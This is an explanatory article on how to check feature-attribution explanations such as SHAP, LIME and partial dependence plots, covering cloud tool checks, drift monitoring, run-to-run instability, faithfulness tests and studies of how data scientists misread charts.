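The test can catch mistakes in handling the files. Suppose the rows of a table have slipped by one place, so that the applicant who scores 80 appears next to the attributions 10, −10 and −10. These imply a prediction of 40, not 80. The sum will also usually differ from the prediction if the attributions came from an older version of the model, or if they are in log-odds (another scale for probabilities, which Clarify offers as an option) and the predictions are not. A Clarify user has to fetch the predictions separately to run this test.

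Vertex reports an approximation error for each explanation, and Google Cloud advises users to consider changing their settings when it exceeds 0.05. For Integrated Gradients, Vertex calculates this error by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in prediction. The error shows whether the software took too few steps between the baseline and the row, as long as the errors in individual attributions don't cancel. For example, if the correct attributions were 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 and the software returned 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, the reported error would be zero because both sets sum to 0.30.

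Google Cloud also recommends using more steps, or more feature orderings for its sampled Shapley method, to get closer to the exact values. It warns that this could change the attributions dramatically. A user can test for this by doubling the number of orderings and checking whether the table stays roughly the same.

Another Vertex check compares the row's prediction with the baseline's. If they differ by less than 0.05, Google Cloud suggests that the user may need another baseline. For example, suppose we divide the loan model's scores by 100, and the baseline is an applicant with a steady income, a small loan and no collateral, who also scores 0.80. Income gets 0 because it is the same in both rows. Loan size and collateral also get 0 because their effects cancel out, as they did with the single-row baseline earlier. The check correctly flags this explanation, which gives all three features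 0 even though the prediction depends heavily on them.

That earlier baseline differed only in having no steady income. It scores 0.60, a difference of 0.20, so it passes the check even though loan size and collateral still get attributions of 0. The right threshold also depends on the model's units. A difference of 0.05 is substantial for a probability, but if a model predicts house prices in dollars, the difference would almost never be below 0.05.

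### Drift alerts

Model Monitor compares a model's global importances in the training data with those in live data. As AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* explains, it scores the match with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure of how similar two rankings are:

nDCG = DCG / iDCG

DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here a(f) is the importance of feature f in the training data, fᵢ is the feature in position i of the training ranking, and f′ᵢ is the feature in the same position of the live ranking. The logarithm gives more weight to the top of the list. If the order hasn't changed, the score is 1. The service raises an alert if the score falls below 0.90.

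Consider a model with training importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the live data, the top two features have swapped places:

| Position | Divide by | Training order | Live order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 → 0.500 | 0.3 → 0.300 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0.3 → 0.189 | 0.5 → 0.315 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 → 0.100 | 0.2 → 0.100 |
| Total | | 0.789 | 0.715 |

The score is 0.715 / 0.789, or about 0.906, so there is no alert even though the model's most important feature has changed. Swapping the top two features triggers an alert only if the gap between their training importances is more than about 27% of iDCG, and here it is 25%. In AWS's more drastic example, a college-admissions model has importances of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. The live data reverse this order completely, which gives a score of 0.69.

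This tolerance is useful because features with nearly equal importance often swap ranks by chance, and an alert each time would be a nuisance. But the formula uses the live importances only to rank the features. If the live values were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 in the original order, the score would be 1, even though the leading feature had lost most of its lead. The problem is worse in the toy loan model, where all three features have an importance of 10. Every possible live ranking scores 1, so the lender could replace the model with one that used only income without setting off the alert. The score also wouldn't change if a feature kept its importance but began to lower predictions instead of raising them, because the importances have no signs.

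When an alert occurs, the log entry gives the score but not which feature's importance changed. According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the check evaluates all the global values together. The user has to compare the two sets of importances to find the cause.

An alert can occur when nothing is wrong. If more people with capital gains start applying, the global importance of that feature will rise, even though the model and its explanation for any given person are the same as before. A score of 1 doesn't show that the attributions are accurate either, because attributions that are wrong in the same way in the training and live data will match perfectly. Drift monitoring is therefore useful mainly for deciding when to check again.

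The replacements that AWS suggests rely heavily on tests of the model's inputs rather than its attributions. In AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, one sample system raises an alert by default when the distributions of more than 30% of the features have changed. This test can trigger an alert even if the ranking of attributions is the same, and it can miss a large change in one crucial feature.

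### Why two runs can disagree

Attributions can also change when the applicants stay the same. There are three common causes, and a user can measure each one by repeating the calculation with everything else held fixed:

| What changes between runs | What stays fixed | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| The random sample of feature subsets or orderings | Model, row, background data | Error from not trying every subset |
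| The background sample | Model, row, and either all subsets or a very large number | Dependence on which rows fill in unknown features |
| The trained model | Background data, row, settings of the explanation method | Dependence on one training run |

The toy model shows how large the first two can be. For the applicant who scores 80, collateral adds 20 points in half of the orderings and nothing in the other half, so an average over 25 random orderings has a standard deviation of 2 points. Using 100 orderings halves that to 1 point.

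Now suppose the software tries every ordering but draws only 100 background rows at random. The attributions then have a standard deviation of about 1 point for income and 1.7 points for loan size and collateral. More orderings won't reduce this variation, because each set of background rows gives different exact attributions. The three features are tied at 10, so even errors this small decide which one comes first, and the ranking will change from run to run.

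#### Changing the background sample

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, measured how much error a small background sample introduces. They compared attributions based on a small sample with those based on a much larger set of rows, using trained neural networks for five datasets, and repeated this 33 times with new samples. They also tested *kernel thinning*, which selects the small sample so that its distribution matches the full data as closely as possible.

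For SHAP and a related method that measures global importance, kernel thinning reduced the average error by 20% to 45% compared with random sampling of the same number of rows, and made the results about 50% more stable. Random sampling typically needed two to three times as many rows to be equally accurate. Selecting the rows took less than a second for a dataset of 20,000, while computing the attributions could take half an hour, so kernel thinning adds almost nothing to the total time. Baniecki and colleagues add that more stable results make it harder for researchers to rerun an explanation until they get one they like.

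A smaller average error doesn't necessarily make the ranking of features stable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times with different samples of 100 background rows, a common size in SHAP tutorials. For one model, a neural network trained on credit records with ten features, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons with random sampling and 32.0% with kernel thinning. Yet the distance between two runs' whole sets of attributions almost never exceeded the researchers' threshold for concern.

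The method could use up to 1,024 feature subsets for each explanation, which is every subset of ten features, so the background sample probably caused nearly all of this disagreement. For a German credit dataset with 16 features, the method also had to sample the subsets, and the experiment couldn't fully separate the two causes. The rankings were still much steadier, with the usual top feature staying first in about 96% to 97% of runs. Instability depends heavily on how close the leading attributions are to each other.

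A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Explanations were generally steadier for predictions above 90% or below 10% than for those near 50%, but for several models of the ten-feature credit data, they were steadier near 50%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that when all the attributions are small, slight changes can reorder them.

Clarify clusters the background rows by default. Hwang and colleagues found that K-means, a common way to do this, greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations were often further from those obtained with the full training data than explanations from random samples were. On the ten-feature credit data, the average distance was roughly three to eight times as large as with random sampling. For a decision tree, 89% of the clustered explanations had a top three that differed from the full-data version by more than the researchers' threshold,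 compared with 6% for random samples. Clustering gives consistent results, but it measures them against a slightly different baseline. The researchers didn't test Clarify itself, but their results suggest that agreement between runs isn't evidence that its default baseline represents the data well.

#### Retraining the model

Hwang and colleagues also retrained their models with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random choices. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did on datasets of 392 and 988 rows, but the background sample mattered more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. This makes sense because a smaller dataset constrains the model less, so retraining can change it more.

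*RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from medical data, using a dataset with 7,129 gene measurements from only 72 leukaemia patients. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in three different ways and trained a model each time. All three models classified their test patients perfectly, but the top-ranked genes differed substantially. A laboratory that paid to investigate the leading genes would therefore have studied different ones depending on the split.

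Their remedy is to train many models on random resamples of the data and add up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over the rows left out of training. They then score the feature with

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) · m² / s

where P₀ is the share of models in which the total is zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals, and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50 if it is never zero. One with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores only 24. The score therefore rewards consistency as well as size, and a feature can rank lower than another that contributes less.

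Xiang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, only ten of which were related to the outcome. With 1,000 retrained models, RoSHAP placed eight of the ten among its top 12 features. It also found eight with ten models. A single SHAP run found four and gave a score of zero to the feature most strongly related to the outcome.

That zero may have been correct for the one model in that run, which may never have used the feature. The mistake would then be drawing a conclusion about the data from a single model. As with the bands around PDPs, retraining helps someone who wants to learn about the data, but not a lender who needs to explain the one model it used to reject an applicant. The comparison also measured RoSHAP against single-run measures, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the formula and how much from training many models. A plain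 average over the same models might have done nearly as well.

Retraining can also give a false sense of certainty. In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) simulated data from known linear models with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. This let them calculate each feature's true importance and check whether an interval contained it. They first built intervals by fitting 100 models and using the spread of their explanations. The intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 51% of the time. The fitted models tended to make the same mistakes, such as dividing credit between the two nearly identical features, so their agreement was weak evidence that the explanations were right. The uncorrected bands around PDPs failed in a similar way.

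Marx and colleagues propose three better methods. The most cautious finds the highest and lowest importance a feature has in any model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. Its intervals always contained the true value, but they were about 16 times as wide as the naive ones, too wide to be much use. A Bayesian method starts from an assumption about which models are plausible, updates it with the data, and samples models from the result. Its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time and were about four times as wide as the naive ones.

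The remaining method, which Marx and colleagues call conformal, starts from the same kind of assumption. It repeatedly picks a plausible model, generates artificial outcomes from it, trains a new model on those outcomes and records how far the new model's explanation is from the true one. The size of these errors determines the width of the interval. The method reached 96%, with intervals slightly wider than the Bayesian ones. When Marx and colleagues deliberately started from a wrong assumption about the average size of the coefficients, the Bayesian method fell to 75%, while the conformal method stayed above 95%.

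They then applied the conformal method to real data. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight had high importance with little uncertainty in a dataset on the fuel economy of cars, but many of the intervals overlapped in a dataset on wine. A bar chart from a single model would have ranked the features in both datasets without showing that the wine data couldn't support the order.

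## Can an explanation be tested against the model it describes?

Many data scientists check an explanation by running a second method and comparing the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 people who used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. Interviewees considered results to disagree when they had different top features, a different order of features or opposite signs for the same feature.

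Nearly all of them thought it made no sense to compare the numbers directly. LIME usually reports slopes near the case, while SHAP reports contributions relative to an average. If an applicant's age is exactly average, a linear model's SHAP attribution for age is 0, however steeply the score rises with age. LIME would report the slope, and both numbers would be correct.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use the model's gradient, which is how steeply the output changes with each input. They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative correlation for some defendants. In news articles, where each word was a feature,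 most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of features, but not always. KernelSHAP and LIME had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into patches.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is noise. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between two runs of LIME on the same cases, so a second method is very unlikely to match LIME perfectly.

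*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that when two methods conflict, which one is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. A conflict is clear evidence of an error only if both methods are meant to compute the same quantity, as KernelSHAP and permutation sampling are when they use the same background rows.

Agreement is weak evidence too, because two methods can miss the same effect. In the toy loan model, the PDP and the ALE curve for loan size agree perfectly, but neither shows its effect. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something they can control during training.

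### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

A better check compares the explanation with the model itself. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to rebuild the predictions from it. Their test has four steps:

1. Compute one curve per feature from the training rows.
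2. Shift each curve up or down so that its average is zero.
3. For each row held back from training, read every curve at that row's value, add up the readings and add the model's average prediction.
4. Compare these sums with the model's own predictions.

The score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the model's predictions)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

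The loan model is score = 50 + 10·x1 + 20·x2·x3. After centring, its PDP for income gives −10 or +10, and the curves for loan size and collateral are flat. Adding the curves to the overall level of 50 gives 50 + 10·x1. The income term contributes 10² = 100 to the variance of the scores and the product term contributes 20² = 400, so the curves recover 100/500, or 20%, of the variance. The procedure fits only the overall level, so a learning algorithm can't fill in what the explanation left out.

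SHAP and LIME give attributions for individual rows, so Selbæk and Hammer first turn them into curves. They divide each feature's values into 20 groups, average the attributions in each group and connect the averages. In the loan model, the +10s and −10s for loan size and collateral cancel out in each group, so SHAP also scores 20%, even though its attributions are exact.

Adding up each row's own attributions would only repeat the additivity check, which made-up attributions can pass. Selbæk and Hammer warn that estimating a new row from the totals of nearby rows has the same flaw.

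### Why independence matters

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the summed PDPs are the best possible *additive summary* of a model, meaning a constant plus one curve per feature. Under squared error, the best single guess for a group of rows is the group's average. With independent features, the PDP at any value equals the average prediction for real rows with that value, because those rows have the same mix of other features as the full dataset. The summed PDPs leave out only interactions, which average to zero at every value of every feature, so no one-feature curve can capture any of them. In the loan model, adding 5 points for a large loan and subtracting 5 for a small one would lower the score from 20% to 15%.

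The proof fails when features depend on one another. Suppose two features take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and always match, and the model multiplies them. Its predictions on the real rows are then 1, 0 and 1. The PDP for the first feature pairs each of its values with every value of the second and averages the results, which always gives 0. The second feature's PDP is flat for the same reason, so neither curve shows how the predictions vary. A better additive summary is half the square of the first feature plus half the square of the second, which matches every prediction on the real rows exactly.

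SHAP summarizes this case equally well. The reference prediction is ⅔, and each feature gets +⅙ in rows that score 1 and −⅓ in rows that score 0. Adding the attributions to the reference prediction gives the correct scores of 1 and 0. Averaging the attributions at each feature value loses no information because every row with that value is identical.

### What the test found

Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic ones. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, with 20 random splits into training and test rows. These are the average scores on the real data:

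| Method | Original curves | Each curve rescaled to fit the model | Curves shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The difference between ALE and PDP was not statistically significant. The ranking of SHAP and PDP depended on the data. SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets but was slightly worse on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average.

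The last column is a control in which Selbæk and Hammer kept the heights of each curve but attached them to the wrong feature values. Every score fell below zero, so the scores do depend on what an explanation contains. In a second control, they dropped the explanations and averaged the model's predictions at each feature value. After rescaling, this scored 0.781, below SHAP, ALE and PDP, so the averaging step alone doesn't account for SHAP's result.

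Rescaling reduced SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018. Most of the original gap therefore came from the size of the curves rather than their shape. LIME gained even more from rescaling because its default settings shrink its coefficients.

Users can rescale their own PDPs to check whether the features are dependent. If the features are independent, rescaling can't improve the summary, except through sampling noise. A clear improvement therefore suggests dependence, although its size is hard to interpret. In synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, rescaling raised the PDP score by 59% for neural networks but only 4% for random forests.

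Selbæk and Hammer left two real datasets out of the study. In one, more than 60% of the columns had only two values, which gives the methods little room to differ. In the other, magic_telescope, the PDPs for a support vector machine did so much worse than predicting the average that this one model dominated the pooled results. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out magic_telescope removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. The average of 0.702 therefore makes PDPs look somewhat better than they would with that dataset included. The researchers also never varied the number of groups used to build the SHAP and LIME curves.

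On the classification datasets, Selbæk and Hammer also used the summed SHAP curves to predict the real outcomes. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. The black boxes averaged 0.917, the SHAP curves 0.895, and an additive model trained directly on the outcomes 0.900. Selbæk and Hammer take this as modest support for using a black box with explanations. It could equally support using the additive model, whose average AUC is 0.017 lower than the black boxes' but whose curves are necessarily faithful because they are the model itself.

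An explanation can score low without being wrong. The loan curves score 20% because they omit the interaction, and adding a two-feature plot that shows it would not raise the score. An explanation can also score high while naming the wrong features. If income and savings were always equal, curves that attributed the predictions entirely to savings would perfectly reproduce a model that used only income.

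Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, found a similar gap in practice. They measured both how well the sum of an explanation's parts predicted the model's output and how accurate the individual parts were. The rank correlation between these two measures ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across seven combinations of data and model.

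### Can the quality measures be trusted?

Software libraries offer dozens of other scores for explanations. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them, along with their own. They added increasing amounts of noise to the explanation curves or shuffled them, then checked whether each score rated the original as better than the damaged version. Random guessing would pick the original 50% of the time.

| Measure | What earns a good score | Preferred the original to mild noise | Preferred the original to shuffled curves |
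|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Groups of features with larger attributions change the prediction more when averages replace them | 94% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the model | The summed curves match the predictions | 93% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | The explanation changes little when the row changes slightly | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | The attributions predict the effect of small random changes | 76% | 35% |
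| Sparseness | A few features get most of the credit | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | A few features get most of the credit (a different formula) | 34% | 28% |

Shuffling the income curve in the loan model would swap its two heights, so the curve would wrongly show that a steady income subtracts 20 points. Infidelity usually gave better scores to explanations damaged in this way than to the originals. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because infidelity depends mostly on the size of the attributions, which shuffling preserves.

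The sparseness and complexity metrics gave better scores to damaged explanations than to intact ones at every level of noise. Random noise tends to inflate the attributions of a few features, which makes the explanation look simpler. Neither metric is meant to measure faithfulness, but a user who sees them in the same report could easily assume that a better score means a better explanation.

Max-sensitivity did well, but it would also give a perfect score to software that returned the same attributions for every applicant. It probably detected the damage because noisy and shuffled curves change abruptly, so it could miss a smooth error. The experiment may also favour the rebuilding test, since it damages the same curves that the test uses.

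In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) report less encouraging results than Selbæk and Hammer's. They used 52,000 images to test existing measures on decision trees, for which they could write down perfect explanations. Even the best measure was 30% away from the value a perfect explanation should get, and they concluded that none was reliable enough for real use. The two studies used different measures and data, so they don't contradict each other, but before relying on a measure, a user would be wise to try it on a deliberately damaged explanation.

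A good faithfulness score doesn't show that people will find an explanation useful. In tests on images, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that some of the methods that helped people least scored among the highest on a faithfulness measure.

### Changing an input and running the model again

A user can check whether an explanation wrongly credits savings instead of income by changing the savings entry and running the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the model isn't using savings for that applicant. This *intervention test* doesn't require a second explanation method or a record of who repaid.

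Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied such tests to SHAP and LIME. They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on ratings of red wine, then kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 and 27. For each test row, they shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and checked whether the model responded as the attributions suggested:

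| Expected response | SHAP failures, houses | LIME failures, houses | SHAP failures, wine | LIME failures, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Features with almost no attribution have almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features' effects are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

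In the second row, a change in the explanation also counted as an effect. The attributions ranked effects less well on the wine data, possibly because its 11 chemical features are correlated.

Spieker and colleagues also looked at pairs of models for which SHAP ranked different features highest. In most of these pairs, the models' sensitivities did not differ in the way the explanations implied. Spieker and colleagues suggest that many differences between the explanations of equally good models come from the explanation method rather than from the models.

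They warn that a failure doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. In the loan model, the applicant who scores 80 has exact Shapley values of 10, 10 and 10, but would lose 20 points without the income and 40 without the collateral. These values fail the third test even though they are correct.

The test therefore has to match the claim. For the loan model, these would be fair matches:

| Claim | Test |
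|---|---|
| This applicant would lose 20 points without a steady income | Change the income entry and run the model again |
| The model ignores loan size | Change the loan size for many applicants and look at each result separately, since the average would show no effect |
| The Shapley value of collateral is 10 | Recompute it with every ordering and the same background rows |

Shanklin and colleagues similarly split each faithfulness measure into the inputs compared, the response that counts as favourable and the rule for combining the results. Anyone who reports a score should be able to defend all three choices. The choice of inputs matters especially when features are correlated, for the same reason as with PDPs.

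Another kind of test removes the top-ranked features and retrains the model. If the explanation ranked the right features highest, accuracy should fall quickly. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, used this test to compare five methods, including SHAP and LIME, on census and credit-card data. The scores differed by less than 0.01, so the test barely separated the methods. Retraining also produces a new model, which may find the same information in other columns, so the result reflects which features carry information in the data more than what the original model did.

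Intervention tests are most convincing when users can choose the inputs and run the deployed model themselves. A model's owner can make its explanations look harmless, so checks on material the owner supplies do not rule out concealment.

### Models with a known answer

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know. Carmichael and Scheirer did this with 2,000 synthetic formulas, and with models that were trained on real data and whose structure let them read off each part's contribution. When a model combined two features in one term, they compared the sum of the two attributions with that term. SHAP passes this test in the loan model because the attributions of loan size and collateral add up to the value of their joint term.

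For the real datasets, Carmichael and Scheirer measured error on a scale where 0 is perfect. SHAP's error was at most 0.003 on three tabular datasets and 0.049 on images of digits. LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949 and PDP's from 0.278 to 0.821. All the methods did worse on the synthetic formulas as the number of features and interactions grew. The models for the real datasets had a simpler additive structure than most neural networks, so SHAP's low errors may not carry over to those networks.

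Testing an explanation requires a known answer about the model, not just about the data. Katakam generated data in which only five or six of 20 features affected the outcome, trained neural networks on them, and counted any credit given to the other features as an error. By this standard, SHAP assigned 16% of its credit to irrelevant features in the simplest task and 50% in a task with interactions.

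But the networks in the harder tasks had memorised their training data perfectly and got about 15% of the test rows wrong. They may well have learned to use the irrelevant features, in which case some of the attributions counted as SHAP's errors correctly described the networks. Katakam's own method did better on this measure, but it filters out weak patterns in the model's behaviour, so it could score well by leaving out features that the network used.

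Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this problem by building small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour. In one network, a second feature cancels the effect of the first. The paper compares testing explanations against these networks to the unit tests that programmers use to check one piece of code at a time. The tests revealed a discrepancy in a popular explanation library's implementation of a method.

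Before explaining a real model, users can run a similar test by entering the toy lender's formula and its eight kinds of applicant, then checking whether their software returns 10, 10 and 10 for the applicant who scores 80. Any other result would reveal a problem with the software or its settings, though passing the test wouldn't guarantee accurate estimates for a model with 100 features.

Known answers can also be used to catch explanations that only sound sensible. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses them to test explanations written by language models. The researchers removed glucose, the most important feature, from a diabetes model and retrained it. They did the same with prior crimes in COMPAS data and loan amount in German credit data. An explanation that still credits glucose is wrong about the retrained model, even if it sounds reasonable to a doctor. The test then turns each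 explanation into five specific predictions of what the model would do if someone edited the case.

### Scrambling the model

A *randomisation test* checks whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. The tester replaces the model's fitted numbers with random ones, or retrains the model on data with shuffled outcomes, then runs the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't be describing anything the original model learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced these checks in 2018, as Katakam recounts.

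Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared explanations on 32 datasets but left out tests of whether an explanation changes when the model does. They consider these tests more useful for deep neural networks than for models of tabular data. Leaving them out seems reasonable for KernelSHAP, because it works only from the model's outputs and its attributions will almost always change when those outputs do. The tests are more informative for methods that could produce a convincing picture from the input alone, for example by tracing the edges in a photograph.

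Passing this test is only weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct. A method that gave every attribution the wrong sign would still pass, because its explanations would change with the model.

### SHAP inside a language model

Researchers also use attributions to study the internals of language models, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can examine them one by one. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP finds the features that matter in GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

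The researchers used film reviews and a list of 32,768 internal features of a language model. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to tell from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes. Then they increased 116 of the features one at a time in the language model itself and measured how much more or less strongly it favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

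Xie and Al-Moubayed found that features with larger attributions tended to have larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. They detected no relation between the sign of an attribution and the direction of the effect. The finding about size is fragile, because no correlation remained significant when they repeated the analysis with random sets of 20 features and corrected for the number of tests.

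For the neural-network probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much more closely than any of them did with the interventions. A researcher who had only compared the methods with one another would have been far too confident about which features mattered to the language model.

SHAP's values are exact for the linear probe, but the interventions measured the language model, so the low correlations don't show that SHAP calculated anything incorrectly. A probe can use a feature that happens to accompany positive reviews, even if the language model barely uses it.

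Averaging may also explain the missing direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average in the explained reviews and its average in the background reviews. Both sets were random samples from the same collection, so the size and sign of this difference are largely due to chance. The probe's weights don't depend on this difference, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41. SHAP values for individual reviews also had a weak positive correlation with direction, between 0.09 and 0.14.

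Xie and Al-Moubayed then edited 200 sentences so that they knew the source of each change in sentiment. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP was fairly good at picking out the internal features whose activity had changed, with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features, each too slightly to detect.

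## Do data scientists notice when an explanation is wrong?

A user can often expose a false explanation by changing one input and rerunning the model, but only someone who already suspects a problem is likely to do this. In many companies that person is a data scientist looking at a chart. Experiments on what data scientists notice go back to 2020, when Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested two widely used explanation tools in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their daily work, then built six common problems into an exercise.

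Eleven people from a large technology company did the exercise, including machine-learning researchers, data scientists and interns. Each received a notebook (a document that combines code with its results) containing 1994 US census records, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one explanation tool. Five used SHAP, and six used InterpretML's version of a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which predicts by adding up one curve per feature. Its charts show those curves, so they describe the model exactly.

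| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | People who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age 38, the average, replaced the real age of 10% of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well now, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |
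| Redundant features | Two columns both recorded education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in the groups 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Too few cases | A question asked how to improve the model, given explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues report that people found 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the counts in the table give an average of 2.6. The scoring was generous, since people earned credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion in their answer to the relevant question, or for any call for more testing.

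The average combines problems that people noticed at very different rates. Most people saw that the data were old and that 20 cases were too few, but the questions about these problems partly gave the answers away. The other four problems were faults in the data that people had to spot for themselves. Eleven people each had the chance to catch all four, and together they caught 11 out of a possible 44.

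The altered ages produced an obvious spike at 38 in the chart for age. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the ages, found that the result matched SHAP and gave a confidence rating of 7 out of 7. The test used the same altered ages as the model, so the match was no evidence that the ages were right. The group rated its understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0.

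The explanations in this exercise were accurate, since the models had learned to expect high incomes at age 38 and the charts showed this. The exercise therefore tested whether people could use accurate charts to find bad data, which is a different skill from spotting an inaccurate chart. It had no comparison group working without a tool, so it can't show whether the charts helped or hindered people.

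### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues used false charts in a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. They recruited through company mailing lists and social media, and dropped another 56 responses that contained gibberish or the same text in every box. Each person saw charts from either SHAP or the GAM. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names in the global ranking and in the explanations of single predictions, so that the features that contributed least appeared most important, and vice versa. In the toy lender's case, an unused phone number would be at the top of the ranking and steady income at the bottom.

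The researchers announced eight outcomes before they analysed the data:

| Outcome | Wrong labels compared with correct ones |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the charts | No difference |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | No difference |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower |
| Mental effort | No difference |
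| Stated suspicions about the data or model | No difference, and few in any group |
| Stated suspicions about the explanation tool | No difference, and few in any group |
| Rating of the model as ready for deployment | No difference |

It makes sense that reading accuracy stayed the same. One question asked for the third most important feature according to the explanation, and anyone who can find the third bar will answer correctly, even if its label is false. People can therefore read a chart correctly without noticing that it is wrong.

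Kaur and colleagues reasonably find the drop in confidence in the model reassuring, because it means that people weren't won over by the mere presence of a chart. But the researchers had changed the labels and left the model alone, so people should have doubted the explanations, and confidence in those didn't detectably fall. Perhaps people saw odd features at the top of the ranking, assumed the ranking was accurate and concluded that the model relied on odd features. The ratings don't record anyone's reasoning, so this is a guess, but it would be the confusion between a bad model and a bad explanation that Dembinsky and colleagues described.

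Despite any doubts they had, about two-thirds of people leaned towards using the model. Only 18.3% rated it as unready for deployment, and 14.2% were neutral. Many relied on intuition or made up a story to fit the charts. One person, who had seen correct labels, approved of how the model treated widowed people because they thought widowed people were more likely to inherit money. Others were stricter, including one who refused to consider deployment without an overall test score and a confidence interval.

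The participants could judge the explanations almost only by whether they seemed plausible. They saw saved results from other people's exploration of the data and couldn't run the model, so they couldn't make even the simplest check. A less absurd error would have been harder still to catch. If the researchers had swapped two similar features, such as income and savings in a loan model, the chart would have looked sensible. The survey is good evidence of how people judge a chart by its appearance, but not of how often a data scientist with access to the model would catch the same error.

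### What people think the numbers mean

The survey also asked people to describe the axes of the charts they had just used. In each type of chart, one axis showed a score, labelled "Shap value" for SHAP and "Score" for the GAM. These were the descriptions of that axis:

| Description | Single prediction | One feature | Global ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
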